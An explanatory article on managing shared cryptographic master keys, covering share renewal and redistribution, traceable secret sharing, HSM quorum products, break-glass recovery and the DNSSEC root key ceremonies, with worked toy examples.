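*Ciphertext-Policy ABE for NC1 Circuits with Constant-Size Ciphertexts from Succinct LWE* (Liu, Zhang and Fu, 2026) presents a lattice scheme in which the encrypted data does not grow with the length of the rule. Like lattice-based threshold decryption, the scheme uses secret sharing with multipliers of 0 and 1 to keep errors small. It depends on a stronger assumption than standard learning with errors, and its proof covers only attackers who choose which rule to attack before they see the public key.

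### Combining CP-ABE with a split key

For its most sensitive checkpoint, the company may want both a qualified user and the consent of several other people. It can use CP-ABE to decide who may make a request and a split key to decide how many people must agree:

1. The software encrypts the checkpoint with a symmetric key, say 70, and splits that key into two random parts, 25 and 45.
2. It encrypts 25 with CP-ABE under the rule "evaluator and cleared".
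3. It encrypts 45 with the company's ElGamal public key. The officers and executives hold shares of the matching secret key.
4. A cleared evaluator decrypts 25 and asks for approval. If A, C and D agree, they each carry out their part of the ElGamal decryption and send the result to the evaluator, who combines the results to get 45. Adding 25 gives the file's key.

| Who takes part | Gets 25 | Gets 45 | Opens the file |
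|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared evaluator | yes | no | no |
| A, C and D | no | yes | no |
| Cleared evaluator, A and C | yes | no | no |
| Cleared evaluator, A, C and D | yes | yes | yes |
| CP-ABE authority | yes | no | no |

The authority can no longer open the file alone. But if C is also a cleared evaluator, A, C and D can open it without a fourth person. A company that wants to require four different people therefore cannot give its approvers the attributes of a requester.

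The holders could instead share the master secret and approve each new user key. This takes less work because they approve each person once, and that person can then open every file whose rule the key satisfies. With the two-part key, they approve each file separately, but an evaluator who has opened a file can keep that file's key and reuse it without further approval.

A quantum computer would break both halves of this design, since ElGamal is vulnerable too. If the company used lattice-based threshold encryption for the approvers' half, an attacker with a quantum computer could bypass the check on the evaluator's attributes but would still need one officer and two executives.

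## What happens when staff leave or the rule changes?

Executive E is leaving the company, and F will take E's place. E has a share of the master key, and the company can't be sure of getting back every copy of that share. It could create a new key, but it would then have to re-encrypt whatever the old one protects and send a new public key to everyone who uses the current one. Keeping the key and replacing the shares is much less work, but it doesn't always solve the problem.

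| Event | Usual response |
|---|---|
| An intruder may have copied too few shares to recover the key | New shares for the same people (*renewal*) |
| E leaves and F joins | New shares for a different group (*redistribution*) |
| The board changes the rule | Redistribution under the new rule |
| Enough shares to recover the key may have leaked | A new key |

### Renewing the shares

An attacker who needs three shares can steal one this year and two more later. In *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues proposed changing all the shares at regular intervals without changing the secret. Each holder splits the number zero under the existing rule and sends the pieces to the others. Everyone adds the pieces they receive to their own share, then erases the old share.

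The company's secret is 42 (mod 101), with shares of 60 for each officer, 94 for C, 4 for D and 15 for E. Suppose the pieces add up to 5 for each officer, 2 for C, 9 for D and 16 for E. The new shares are 65 for each officer, 96 for C, 13 for D and 31 for E. A, C and D still get 65 + 2 × 96 − 13 = 244, which is 42 modulo 101.

If an intruder copied C's share (94) before the renewal and A's (65) and D's (13) after it, the same calculation gives 38, which is not the secret. Every possible secret fits those three numbers equally well, because the intruder doesn't know how C's share changed.

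Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years. With weekly renewal, an attacker has one week, rather than five years, to collect enough shares. For a rough calculation, suppose an intruder has a 0.1% chance each week of copying any given share, independently of the others. Without renewal, the chance of collecting an authorized set within five years is about 1 in 18. With weekly renewal, it falls to about 1 in 640,000, if the intruder loses access to each device before the next renewal.

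That condition matters because an intruder who copied D's 4 and can also read the 9 sent to D will know that D's new share is 13. In the 1995 protocol, the holders therefore also replace the keys that protect their messages. The protocol requires more than half of the holders to be honest in each period, and it uses Feldman's checks to stop anyone from dealing shares of a number other than zero, which would change the key. *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Nikov, Nikova and Preneel, 2007) describes two kinds of attack on renewal in schemes meant to withstand unlimited computing power, so a design that is secure without renewal may need a new proof once renewal is added.

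The same idea can restore a lost share. If E's device fails, C and D can agree on a random line that is zero at E's position, x = 3, such as 10(x − 3). Each adds the line's value at their own position to their share, and they send E the results, 74 and 95. E extends the line through these two points to x = 3 and gets 2 × 95 − 74 = 116, which is 15 modulo 101. This restores E's share without revealing C's or D's share to E.

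Renewal is still used. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) applies it to ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers.

### Replacing E with F

Renewal gives new shares to the same people under the same rule. Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, showed how to change both without recovering the secret:

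1. Each member of an old authorized set treats their own share as a secret and splits it under the new rule.
2. Each new holder combines the pieces they receive, using the multipliers with which the old set would have recovered the secret.
3. The old holders erase their old shares and the pieces they sent.

When E leaves, A, C and D can act as the old authorized set, starting from the original shares. Their multipliers are 1, 2 and −1. The new rule has the same form as the old one, and F takes E's position, x = 3. A splits 60 into 10 for the officers and 50 for the executives, and hides the 50 in the random line 50 + 3x. C and D split their shares the same way.

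| Share being split | Piece for A and B | Piece for C | Piece for D | Piece for F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's 60 | 10 | 53 | 56 | 59 |
| C's 94 | 20 | 80 | 86 | 92 |
| D's 4 | 30 | 77 | 79 | 81 |
| **New share** | **20** | **35** | **48** | **61** |

F's new share, for example, is 59 + 2 × 92 − 81 = 162, which is 61 modulo 101. B, D and F can now recover the secret, since 20 + 3 × 48 − 2 × 61 = 42. If E offered the old 15 in place of F's share, B and D would get 33.

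The method works because recovering the three old shares from their pieces and then combining them gives the same result as combining the pieces first. Nobody sees the key, because nobody has to recover the old shares and combine them.

Desmedt and Jajodia found that RSA shares, which are whole numbers instead of remainders, get longer with each redistribution. ElGamal shares stay the same size.

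### Requiring three of four executives

Suppose the board later appoints a fourth executive, G, and raises the executives' threshold from 2-of-3 to 3-of-4. In the company's scheme, the executives share the secret minus the officers' number, which is now 42 − 20 = 22. C and D can redistribute this number by splitting their shares with parabolas instead of lines:

- C splits 35 with 35 + 4x + 2x², which gives C, D, F and G the pieces 41, 51, 65 and 83.
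- D splits 48 with 48 + 5x + x², which gives them 54, 62, 72 and 84.

Each executive doubles the piece from C and subtracts the piece from D. The new shares are 28, 40, 58 and 82. Any three executives can recover 22. For example, C, D and F compute 3 × 28 − 3 × 40 + 58 = 22.

No officer took part, so two executives could also have lowered the threshold or given a share to an outsider. Any authorized set can pass the key on under any rule. In Sygma, servers called relayers share a key. According to its documentation, the old group keeps full control of the process and decides whom to include.

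Leaving out the officers creates another problem. Their number is still 20, and C's and D's old shares still give 22. If both executives kept copies, they need only one officer to recover the key, whatever the new rule requires. If an officer takes part, as in E's replacement, the officers' number changes too. C and D can then use their old shares only with an officer who also kept the old number.

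### Checking that the key has not changed

A dishonest holder can ruin a redistribution without anyone noticing at first. Suppose D splits 5 instead of 4 when F joins. D's pieces are consistent with each other, and so are the new shares, but the new shares now reconstruct 41 instead of the company's key. If everyone then erases the old shares, the company loses its key.

Wong, Wang and Wing found in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems* that adding Feldman's checks to Desmedt and Jajodia's method doesn't prevent this, because those checks prove only that the pieces are consistent with some number. Wong and colleagues therefore added a test of whether the old shares combine to the right secret.

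With the toy numbers from the ElGamal example, A, C and D publish 8^60 = 601, 8^94 = 515 and 8^4 = 454 (mod 607). The new holders calculate 601 × 515² / 454 and get 201, the company's public key. If D had used 5 instead of 4, D would have had to publish 8^5 = 597, and the result would have been 101. *Pivot* (2026), a protocol for servers that share a long-lived key, also requires each old server to prove that it is splitting its real share.

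Finding out who cheated can be harder. If the new holders learn the public values only from the old holders, the cheaters can all report the same false values. The new holders can't rely on a majority vote, because most of the old holders taking part may be dishonest. They have to try again with a different set of old holders. Wong and colleagues calculate that an m-of-n scheme may need up to C(n, m) − C(n − m + 1, m) restarts, which is nine for a 3-of-5 threshold and 184,745 for 10-of-20. A company can avoid these restarts by keeping a trusted record of every share's public value, which would let it identify D immediately.

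Wong and colleagues also prove that an attacker with too few old shares and too few new ones cannot combine them to determine the secret.

### Old shares do not expire

Anyone who has copies of A's original 60, C's 94 and E's 15 can still combine them to get 42. Blockchain Commons' *Resharing Shares* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who remove Eve from a 2-of-3 group and add Carol. If Bob secretly keeps his old share, he and Eve can still sign together.

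Vultisig's *Vault Reshare*, a guide for users of a cryptocurrency wallet, warns that resharing creates a parallel set of shares and that the old shares can still sign together. By contrast, Ripple's *key restructuring* describes a system that makes the old shares invalid. A provider can do this if it controls every device and backup that has a share, but the protection comes from deleting the old shares.

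Desmedt and Jajodia point out that the only people who need to erase their old shares are a group who could together have blocked use of the key under the old rule. When E leaves, this group could be A and B, or C and D. If either pair erases every copy of their shares, E cannot find enough old shares to recover the key, even if everyone else keeps theirs.

The danger grows if people don't erase their shares. Suppose all five original holders leave over ten years and each keeps a copy. Even if the company replaced them all correctly, 12 different combinations of these former employees can still recover the key.

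WithPCI's *3.7.5 Retirement, replacement, or destruction of cryptographic keys* reproduces the payment card industry's security standard, which requires companies to have procedures for replacing keys, as they deem necessary, when someone who knows an unencrypted part of a key leaves or changes roles. Replacing the master key after every departure would be excessive if most old shares are verifiably gone. A reasonable policy is to keep a list of the old shares that nobody can account for and replace the key when one more share would make them an authorized set. In the company, losing track of E's share alone wouldn't require replacement, but losing track of both D's and E's would, because an officer's old share would complete the set.

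### What a new key can and cannot protect

After creating a new master key, the company can *rewrap* each file's symmetric key (its *data key*) by encrypting it under the new master key. Alternatively, it can re-encrypt the whole file with a new data key.

The three options require very different amounts of work. To replace E, three old holders each send one number to each of five new holders, for a total of 15 numbers, or 480 bytes for a 256-bit key, plus the public values for the checks. Rewrapping a data key changes less than a kilobyte per file, but an old authorized set has to help decrypt each data key one last time. Re-encrypting a 2-terabyte checkpoint at 2 gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes. Re-encrypting 10,000 such checkpoints would take one machine 116 days, or 100 machines a little over a day.

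| What an attacker has | After redistribution | After rewrapping | After re-encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough old shares, and a file copied before the change | can open it | can open it | can open it |
| Enough old shares, and a file copied only afterwards | can open it | cannot | cannot |
| The old data key, and a file copied only afterwards | can open it | can open it | cannot |

Rewrapping is enough if the company is worried about old shares but has no reason to think that anyone copied a data key. If someone may have copied one, the company needs to re-encrypt the file, which is practical for its most valuable checkpoints. As with replacing CP-ABE keys, none of the three options protects a file that the attacker has already copied.

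### Tracing holders who sell their shares

The company can't stop E from keeping a share, but it may be able to identify a holder who sells one. *Traceable secret sharing* addresses the case where sellers put their shares into a program that recovers the secret once a buyer adds the missing ones. In *Traceable Secret Sharing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem showed how to trace such a program under a threshold rule without looking at the program's code.

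Suppose C, whose original share is 94, sells a program that recovers the executives' number when given one more executive's share. The company buys it and enters two made-up shares for position x = 5, with values 0 and 1. The program returns 67 and 92. The difference, 25, depends only on the seller's position. It would have been 33 for D and 49 for E, so the seller is C.

In the real scheme, the dealer chooses the positions at random from a very large range, so each share is two numbers instead of one. The tracing method also works when several people have combined their shares, and when the program sometimes gives wrong answers. A further safeguard prevents the owner of the secret from framing an honest holder.

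The company's scheme is not traceable for officers, because A and B have the same share. *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Farràs and Guiot, 2025) presents a traceable scheme that works for any monotone rule and does not rely on limits to an attacker's computing power. However, it hides the rule from the holders, which is awkward here because the company's officers and executives all know it.

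*Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that sellers can easily build programs that defeat the guarantees of earlier schemes. In its model, each program comes with a list of the people whose shares a buyer must enter. The paper gives a traceable scheme for cases in which the list includes none of the sellers, and proves that tracing is impossible without a restriction of this kind. The scheme uses indistinguishability obfuscation, the extremely computation-heavy technique also used for growing groups of holders. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) removes the need for obfuscation, but also proves an impossibility result for programs that remember earlier queries.

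Tracing can only deter people from selling shares. The company has to get hold of the program first, and it can't trace an authorized set. A, C and D could recover the key together and sell it, and nothing in the key would show who had sold it.

### A working order for E's departure

The company should replace E before E's last day, while any two of the three executives can take part in the redistribution. After E leaves, both C and D must take part, and if either is unreachable, the company cannot replace E without E's help.

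1. **Bring the right people together.** One officer and two executives have to split their old shares. All five new holders, A, B, C, D and F, have to be online to receive the pieces. Someone outside the group should confirm that the board has approved F, since the mathematics would accept anybody.
2. **Check the new shares.** Each new holder runs Wong and colleagues' tests against the company's own record of its public key.
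3. **Use them once.** A, C and F decrypt a test message, and then B, D and F decrypt another. Together, these tests use all five new shares.
4. **Destroy the old ones.** All the old holders, including E, erase their old shares, the pieces they sent or received, and any backups. A phone's automatic backup can preserve a share that its owner believes is gone.
5. **Record what happened.** The log should include the date, the old and new rules, who attended, the public values of the new shares, the test results and who confirmed erasing what. It should also list any old share that is unaccounted for. It must never contain the shares themselves.
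6. **Decide whether to replace the key.** The company checks how close the missing old shares come to an authorized set.

An organization has to test new shares before erasing the old ones, because a mistake in the new shares would otherwise destroy the key. Smart cards control Entrust's hardware security modules (HSMs, tamper-resistant devices that store and use keys), and Entrust's *Replace the ACS* likewise tells administrators to back up the updated key data and test the new cards before erasing the old ones. Replacing operators' cards requires a quorum of administrators' cards, according to Entrust's *Replace OCS and softcards*, so operators cannot choose their own successors.

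## Should mathematics or a hardware device enforce the rule?

A company can also enforce its rule without splitting the master key. It can keep the whole key in a hardware security module (HSM) or an online service that counts approvals before using the key.

Without an executive, A and B don't have enough information to compute a split key. An HSM holds the whole key, so only its software and casing prevent them from using it. But that software can also check a date or record a name, which shares cannot do.

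Many commercial products combine the two approaches. Several people hold shares of a password or a backup key, while the HSM keeps the key used for everyday operations. A buyer therefore has to find out what the quorum (the required number of approvers) controls.

### Cards that hold real shares

Entrust's nShield HSMs use two kinds of smart card. Operator cards control the keys that applications use, and administrator cards control recovery, replacement and configuration. According to Entrust's *nShield Security World v13.9.6 Management Guide* (2026), each operator card stores a fragment of the keys that encrypt the application keys, and K of the N cards in a set are enough to rebuild them. The fragments are true shares, but once enough people insert their cards, the HSM has the whole application key. With a standard set, the HSM drops the key when someone removes the last card from the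 reader. With a *persistent* set, the key can stay loaded until a time limit expires.

Thales's Luna HSMs can split the login secret for a role, such as security officer, into shares on up to 16 USB keys, with a different threshold for each role. Thales's *Multifactor Quorum Authentication* describes an option called activation, which lets applications use the HSM with an ordinary password after the quorum has logged in. The holders might then meet once in January to start a server that signs payments all year, unless the HSM restarts or loses power.

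Microsoft's Azure Managed HSM uses a quorum only for recovery. To rebuild the HSM after a disaster, a customer needs an encrypted file called the *security domain*. According to Microsoft, the customer supplies at least three public keys, and the service uses Shamir's scheme so that a chosen number of the matching private keys can decrypt the file. Role permissions determine who may perform each operation, including everyday decryption, according to Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*.

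### Approvals that are only signatures

In Amazon's AWS CloudHSM service, approvers sign a digital token with their own private keys instead of holding shares, and the HSM counts the signatures. AWS's list of operations that can require a quorum includes administrative work, such as creating users, and several uses of individual keys, such as signing, sharing a key with another user, and *wrapping* or *unwrapping* (encrypting one key with another, or reversing this). The list does not include ordinary decryption.

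Google's Single-tenant Cloud HSM also counts signatures, but only for changes to the HSM itself. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud HSM architecture*, every such change requires at least two approvers, who sign with private keys that the customer creates outside Google.

Since 2025, cloud providers have offered similar approvals for operations outside HSMs. AWS launched Multi-party approval in June 2025 to let a group of trusted people restore isolated backups even if an attacker had taken over the account that owned them (AWS, 2025). In April 2026, AWS extended it to imports of the root certificates that its payment system trusts. The service still covers only a short, fixed list of operations, so a company can't attach it to whichever keys it chooses (AWS, *What is Multi-party approval?*). The data platform Snowflake has also introduced a second-person check for critical account operations,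 including managing some encryption keys, according to its *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026).

### Products that can count groups separately

Two other HSM makers support compartmented rules directly. Securosys' *Authorization Policy* gives the example of a key that can decrypt only with the approval of one of seven board members and three of six security officers. The company could use the same form to require approval from one of two officers and two of three executives. Fortanix's *Group Quorum Policy* lets a customer combine quorums from named groups with "and" or "or" and apply the combined rule to decryption and signing.

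The settings around the rule matter as much as the rule. Securosys has separate rules for using a key, changing its policy, blocking it and unblocking it, and an empty rule allows the operation without any approval. If the board fills in the rule for use but leaves the rule for changes empty, an attacker can rewrite the policy before using the key. In Fortanix's product, *plugins* (customers' own programs that run inside the service) bypass the quorum unless their code requests its approval. Adding a plugin requires approval, so the approvers have to read the code.

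| Product | What the quorum controls | What approvers supply | Separate groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrust nShield | key use, recovery, configuration | shares of encryption keys | no |
| Thales Luna | logging in to a role, copying keys between HSMs | shares of a login or copying secret | no |
| AWS CloudHSM | administration, signing, wrapping and unwrapping | signatures | no |
| Azure Managed HSM | disaster recovery | private keys that open the recovery file | no |
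| Google Single-tenant Cloud HSM | changes to the HSM | signatures | no |
| AWS Multi-party approval | a fixed list of account operations | votes | no |
| Securosys | key use, blocking, policy changes | signatures | yes |
| Fortanix | key use (optional), policy changes | votes | yes |

### Building the company's rule from m-of-n quorums

A company whose product offers only m-of-n can put two quorums in series. Suppose the symmetric key for a file is 42. The software splits it into 60 and 83, which add up to 42 modulo 101, and encrypts the two parts with different wrapping keys. Using the wrapping key for 60 requires approval from one of the two officers, and using the wrapping key for 83 requires approval from two of the three executives. This is the split-then-share scheme, except that the HSM's quorums replace the thresholds inside each group.

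The software could instead encrypt 42 with the executives' wrapping key and then encrypt the result with the officers' key. An officer would have to remove the outer layer before the executives could remove the inner one. In either version, anyone who keeps the officer's result can open the file later with only the executives' help.

On an nShield HSM, the officers would have a 1-of-2 set of operator cards and the executives a 2-of-3 set. Entrust recommends a threshold of more than half the cards in a set, so that no two separate groups of them can load the same key. The officers' set departs from this advice because either officer is meant to be able to load the key alone.

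The administrator cards are a bigger problem, because by default a quorum of them can authorize replacements for any set of operator cards. If two IT managers form that quorum, they can make themselves cards from both the officers' and the executives' sets, whatever the board decided. The company can switch off replacement when it first sets up the system, but then it loses a key for good if it loses too many cards.

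A better solution is to give all five holders an administrator card as well and require four of the five. Any four include an officer and two executives, so no team that the board excluded can replace the cards. Four people are harder to gather than three, but a company rarely needs to replace cards. The company also has to check the threshold for each administrative operation, since Entrust allows them to differ.

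CloudHSM's quorum covers unwrapping but not decryption, so the software must store 60 and 83 as wrapped keys. If a wrapping key also allowed ordinary decryption, one user might be able to decrypt a wrapped part as if it were data. The approvers should also check the quorum setting on each part after they unwrap it, because an unwrapped key gets its own setting, according to AWS's *The quorum category in CloudHSM CLI*.

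AWS Multi-party approval can't provide the officers' step because it requires teams of 3 to 20 approvers and at least two approvals. The company could use a stricter 4-of-5 team for the operations that the service covers. With two separate quorums in any of these products, someone who belongs to both groups can approve twice.

### Who can get around the rule?

The main strength of a split key is that no administrator or manufacturer can use it without the shares of an authorized team, but this protection depends on the devices that store the shares. If all five holders use the same vendor's app, they must still trust that vendor, which could send out an update that collects every share.

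An HSM can restrict even an authorized team. A, C and D could secretly combine their shares of a split key and then use it as often as they liked. If the key is in an HSM that doesn't allow exports, they have to return to the device each time they use the key, and the device can record what they do. However, a flaw in the device's firmware could expose the whole key to someone with no approvals.

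The customer may not control that firmware. In Azure Cloud HSM, a separate service from Managed HSM, Microsoft oversees the firmware and the manufacturer maintains the hardware. Customers of Google's single-tenant service can revoke Google's access if they no longer trust it, but according to Google Cloud, this also makes their keys and encrypted data unavailable to them.

Even with shares on separate cards, a customer has to know which device combines them. Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)* shows that in an earlier generation of Luna HSMs, the PIN pad rebuilt the secret and passed it on. In current models, the HSM's firmware rebuilds it. The threshold can be the same in both designs, but an attacker who tampers with the older PIN pad could capture the whole secret.

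The products differ most in what an attacker gains by taking over one administrator's account. A single user with the Managed HSM Administrator role can download a Microsoft Managed HSM's security domain again and encrypt it with new keys, without the old quorum's consent, although Microsoft says that no single person can recover the HSM alone. An attacker who did this with their own keys and also had backups of the customer's keys could rebuild the HSM elsewhere and decrypt the data. The quorum protects against theft of the security domain file but not against this attack. Microsoft recommends alerts for these downloads and tighter control of the role.

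AWS's Multi-party approval had a similar gap. Whoever managed a customer's login system could reset approvers' passwords and vote in their names. Since February 2026, approvers have also had to enter a six-digit code that the service emails to them (AWS, 2026). An attacker who also controlled the customer's email could still read the codes, so AWS sensibly recommends managing the approval team in a separate organization from the one that owns the backups.

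Fortanix requires the existing approvers to agree to any change in the policy, but not to the addition of users to a group. If the policy accepts any two of the group's administrators, someone who can appoint administrators may be able to appoint another one to supply a missing approval. A policy that names A, B, C, D and E individually avoids this.

### Time limits and objections

An HSM can replace the server described earlier, which treats the legal department's silence as consent after 24 hours. In Securosys's product, the company could add a time lock to its officer-and-executives rule and let any one lawyer block the key. A block, however, stops every use of the key, not just the disputed one, until the people named in the unblocking rule lift it.

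In AWS Multi-party approval, by contrast, a request expires after 24 hours. Approvers who have not responded count as having rejected it, according to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*. This is safer when an approver may have missed an email, but attackers can stop an operation by keeping enough approvers offline for a day.

Some HSMs can also limit how many times, or for how long, a key works after each approval. nShield supports this for certain keys in one of its operating modes, so a company could authorize a single decryption instead of use of the key for the rest of the day. Holders of a split key can also approve one operation at a time, as long as nobody reconstructs the key.

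### Keeping a record

Fortanix's product logs the names of the people who approved each operation, whereas a split key may leave no record of which officers took part. The holders can sign their contributions separately, but this creates a record only if they follow the protocol, and they could instead combine their shares at a private meeting that nothing records.

Entrust's HSMs keep tamper-evident logs, which are on by default for new installations since version 13.9 of its software. The logs record when people present cards, but they record each later use of a key only if the organization chooses this when it creates the key. For a master key that people use a few times a year, logging every use adds almost no overhead.

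### Changing the rule, and the time it takes

When E leaves, a company that uses signed approvals can remove E's public key from the list so that E's approval no longer counts. There is no old share to find and erase. Systems that store shares don't have this advantage. Entrust warns that old administrator cards still work with old copies of the HSM's data, which may survive on backup tapes. Its command-line tool for replacing these cards also keeps the original K and N, so a company should choose both numbers carefully at the start.

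Azure's recovery quorum has the same weakness as old shares. A customer can protect the security domain with new keys, but the domain does not change, so a quorum of the old keys will still open an old copy.

Changes to the rule also need approval. CloudHSM administrators can set a quorum for changes to the quorum itself, after which they need other administrators' approval to make them. An AWS Multi-party approval team has to approve changes to its own membership. Without such protection, an attacker could reduce a 3-of-5 quorum to 1-of-5 and then need only one approval.

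Computing time hardly affects the choice when people have to approve each use, because they take minutes or hours to respond. Adding approvers lengthens the wait, and Thales warns that a large M can cause a login to time out before everyone has inserted their USB key. For a server that signs thousands of payments a day, an activated HSM is faster than asking several people each time, but only because nobody approves the individual payments.

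### Shares in separate HSMs

A company can get some of the benefits of both designs by putting shares of the key in two HSMs from different manufacturers. In the earlier ElGamal example, the key, 42, is split into 60 for the officers and 83 for the executives. The officers' HSM would hold 60 and require one approval, and the executives' HSM would hold 83 and require two.

To decrypt a message, each HSM calculates its group's contribution, and the company's software multiplies the two results. Neither HSM ever has the whole key, and both can still apply time limits and keep logs. Both must support this kind of decryption.

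Suppose each HSM has an independent 1% chance per year of a flaw that lets an attacker bypass its quorum. The attacker's chance of bypassing both is then 1 in 10,000. Requiring both HSMs also lowers availability. If each is out of service 1% of the time, the pair is out about 2% of the time, so the company needs a backup of each. It also needs different administrators for the two devices, since one person who controlled both could undo the security benefit.

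For very sensitive data, Microsoft suggests another combination, in which customers use their own offline HSMs to store the private keys that open the security domain. Shamir's scheme then prevents any one holder from opening the recovery file alone, and the HSMs protect each holder's key from theft.

### When each design is the better choice

An HSM or approval service is the better choice when machines use the key constantly, when staff change often, or when the rule includes a deadline or a right to object. It suits a company that already trusts the manufacturer and can prevent any single administrator from changing the rule. Software that requires a second employee to approve access to an AI model's weights is also an approval service, so its strength depends on who administers it.

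A split key is better when the holders belong to organizations that would not trust a shared device, or when the greatest danger is a dishonest administrator. It also suits backup keys, which are rarely used and must remain available even if an HSM or its manufacturer disappears.

The company's master key falls between these cases. Five people use it occasionally, and the board cares most about keeping out unauthorized teams. Two separately managed HSMs would suit the key well if the company can afford them. If the company can buy only one, it should choose a model that supports group rules and apply the officer-and-executives rule to policy changes as well as to use of the key.

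## What if the required people cannot be reached?

The company cannot use its master key when too many holders are ill, traveling or gone, whether shares or an HSM enforce the officer-and-executives rule. A *blocking set* is a group whose absence leaves no authorized set among the remaining holders. In the company, the two officers form a blocking set, and so do any two executives. Under a 3-of-5 threshold, a blocking set needs at least three people.

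### What a stricter rule costs

Suppose each holder is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others. At least one officer is then reachable 99% of the time, and at least two executives 97.2% of the time. Both conditions hold 96.2% of the time, so the key is out of reach for about 14 days a year. A 3-of-5 threshold can be met 99.1% of the time, which reduces this to about three days a year.

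The stricter rule is harder to attack. If an intruder has a 5% chance of compromising each holder, as in the earlier calculation, the chance of the intruder gaining control of the key is 0.071%, compared with 0.116% under 3-of-5.

| Rule | Key usable | Key stolen |
|---|---|---|
| One of two officers, two of three executives | 96.2% | 0.071% |
| The same with a third officer | 97.1% | 0.103% |
| The same with a fourth executive | 98.6% | 0.137% |
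| Three people, at least one of two officers | 98.4% | 0.105% |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | 0.116% |

Appointing another executive improves availability more than appointing another officer, because missing executives cause most of the failures. But it almost doubles the risk of theft.

Real absences are rarely independent. If C and D always travel together, the company's rule works only 89.1% of the time. If there is also a 1% chance that one event, such as a network outage, cuts off all the holders at once, no rule for these five people can work more than 99% of the time.

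### An emergency path is an "or"

A *break-glass path* is an emergency route to the key that does not need the normal set of people. The simplest is a sealed copy of the key in a bank vault. If X is whoever controls the copy, the company's rule becomes:

((A or B) and any two of C, D and E) or X

In Benaloh and Leichter's method, every branch of an "or" gets the same value, so X's share is the whole secret. An attacker can choose whichever branch is easier. If the sealed copy has a 2% chance of being compromised, the total risk is

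1 − (1 − 0.00071) × (1 − 0.02) = 2.07%

This is about 29 times the original risk. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the envelope, however carefully the board chose its officers and executives.

The emergency path can have its own quorum. Suppose a bank, a law firm and an auditor act as custodians, each with a 2% chance of compromise and a 90% chance of being reachable when needed. To require any two of them, the dealer splits the secret 42 using the line 42 + 9x and gives them its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 51, 60 and 69.

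| Emergency path | Key usable | Key stolen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 0.071% |
| One sealed copy | 99.6% | 2.07% |
| Any two of three custodians | 99.9% | 0.19% |
| All three custodians | 99.0% | 0.071% |
| Any two custodians together replace one executive | 98.8% | 0.072% |

Two of three custodians are better than a single envelope on both counts. In the last design, the custodians jointly hold a fourth executive's share, so they cannot use the key without an officer and a real executive. This adds almost no risk of theft, but it doesn't help if both officers are missing. Requiring all three custodians covers that case at a similar risk.

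### Delays, alarms and rehearsals

A forced delay gives the holders time to stop a theft, but a thief who gets an envelope containing the whole key doesn't have to wait. To enforce the delay, the company could put one part of the key in the envelope and the other on a server that alerts all five holders and waits 72 hours before releasing its part. If the holders would miss one alarm in ten, this recovery path adds about 0.2% to the risk of theft instead of 2%, as long as the attacker doesn't also control the server.

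The company also has to decide who can cancel a request. If any one holder can cancel, a single dishonest holder can block a genuine recovery. Requiring two objections avoids this. The delay must be shorter than the time the company can manage without its key.

An emergency path should work only once before someone has to set it up again. Opening an envelope that contains the key exposes the key permanently, so the company must replace it. If the envelope contains an HSM login card instead, the company only has to cancel the card and issue another, unless someone used the old card to export the key.

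Rehearsals can reveal shares that have been lost without anyone noticing. Suppose each of the five holders has a 5% chance per year of unknowingly losing their share. If nobody checks for five years, the chance that the remaining shares can no longer recover the key is about 17%. Checking every year and restoring any missing shares reduces the chance over those five years to about 5%. A rehearsal should cover the whole recovery process, including the safes, card readers and travel arrangements.

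### The internet's root key

Computers use DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures, to check that internet address records are genuine. Its signatures lead back to one key, the *root key-signing key*. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), operates this key and publishes its records under the name IANA. PTI keeps the key in HSMs at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

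IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets different rules for using the key and restoring it from backup. Three of seven *crypto officers* must take part before an HSM will use the key. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists a separate group of seven officers for each of the two sites. PTI keeps encrypted backups of the key at both sites, and five of seven *recovery key share holders* can together recover the key that decrypts them. No officer or share holder may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

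The emergency quorum is therefore stricter than the everyday one, which is sensible because the officers can only switch on an HSM, while the recovery shares and a backup are enough to rebuild the key elsewhere. Under the same assumptions as before, at least three of the seven officers would be reachable 99.98% of the time, and at least five of the seven share holders 97.4% of the time. An attacker would have a 0.38% chance of compromising enough officers and a 0.0006% chance of compromising enough share holders. Either way, the attacker would also have to get into a guarded facility.

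Each share holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. Only three of the seven share holders from 2010 still serve. One seat became vacant in 2021 and got a new holder in 2022. Twelve backup representatives are available to fill vacancies.

PTI normally uses the key four times a year, at filmed ceremonies that each produce about three months of signatures. It planned the 40th ceremony for February 12, 2020, in El Segundo. The day before, staff doing routine maintenance found that one of the two safes would not open. *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (Schneier, 2020) reports that part of the lock would not retract and that PTI could not use its backup date of February 13 either.

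Enough officers had already flown in to meet the quorum of three, but the ceremony also needed both safes, which made each safe a blocking set at that site. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said that PTI could move the ceremony to the second site, in Culpeper, and that DNSSEC service would continue without interruption. The move proved unnecessary. Repairs began on Friday, and on Saturday Davies (2020), the head of PTI, reported that the safe was open and that workers were fitting a new lock. Davies rescheduled the ceremony for midnight UTC, about three days late.

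Two months later, the pandemic made it hard for the officers to travel. They hold the physical keys to deposit boxes at the site, which contain the cards that activate the HSMs. PTI considered drilling three boxes open, according to The Register (2020). Instead, four officers sent their keys to staff, who stood in for them in El Segundo on April 23, as Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) describes. This gave PTI one more key than it needed.

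For that ceremony, the staff could have used the root key without the independent officers. The officers still had to consent to sending in the keys, and the cameras would have recorded any misuse.

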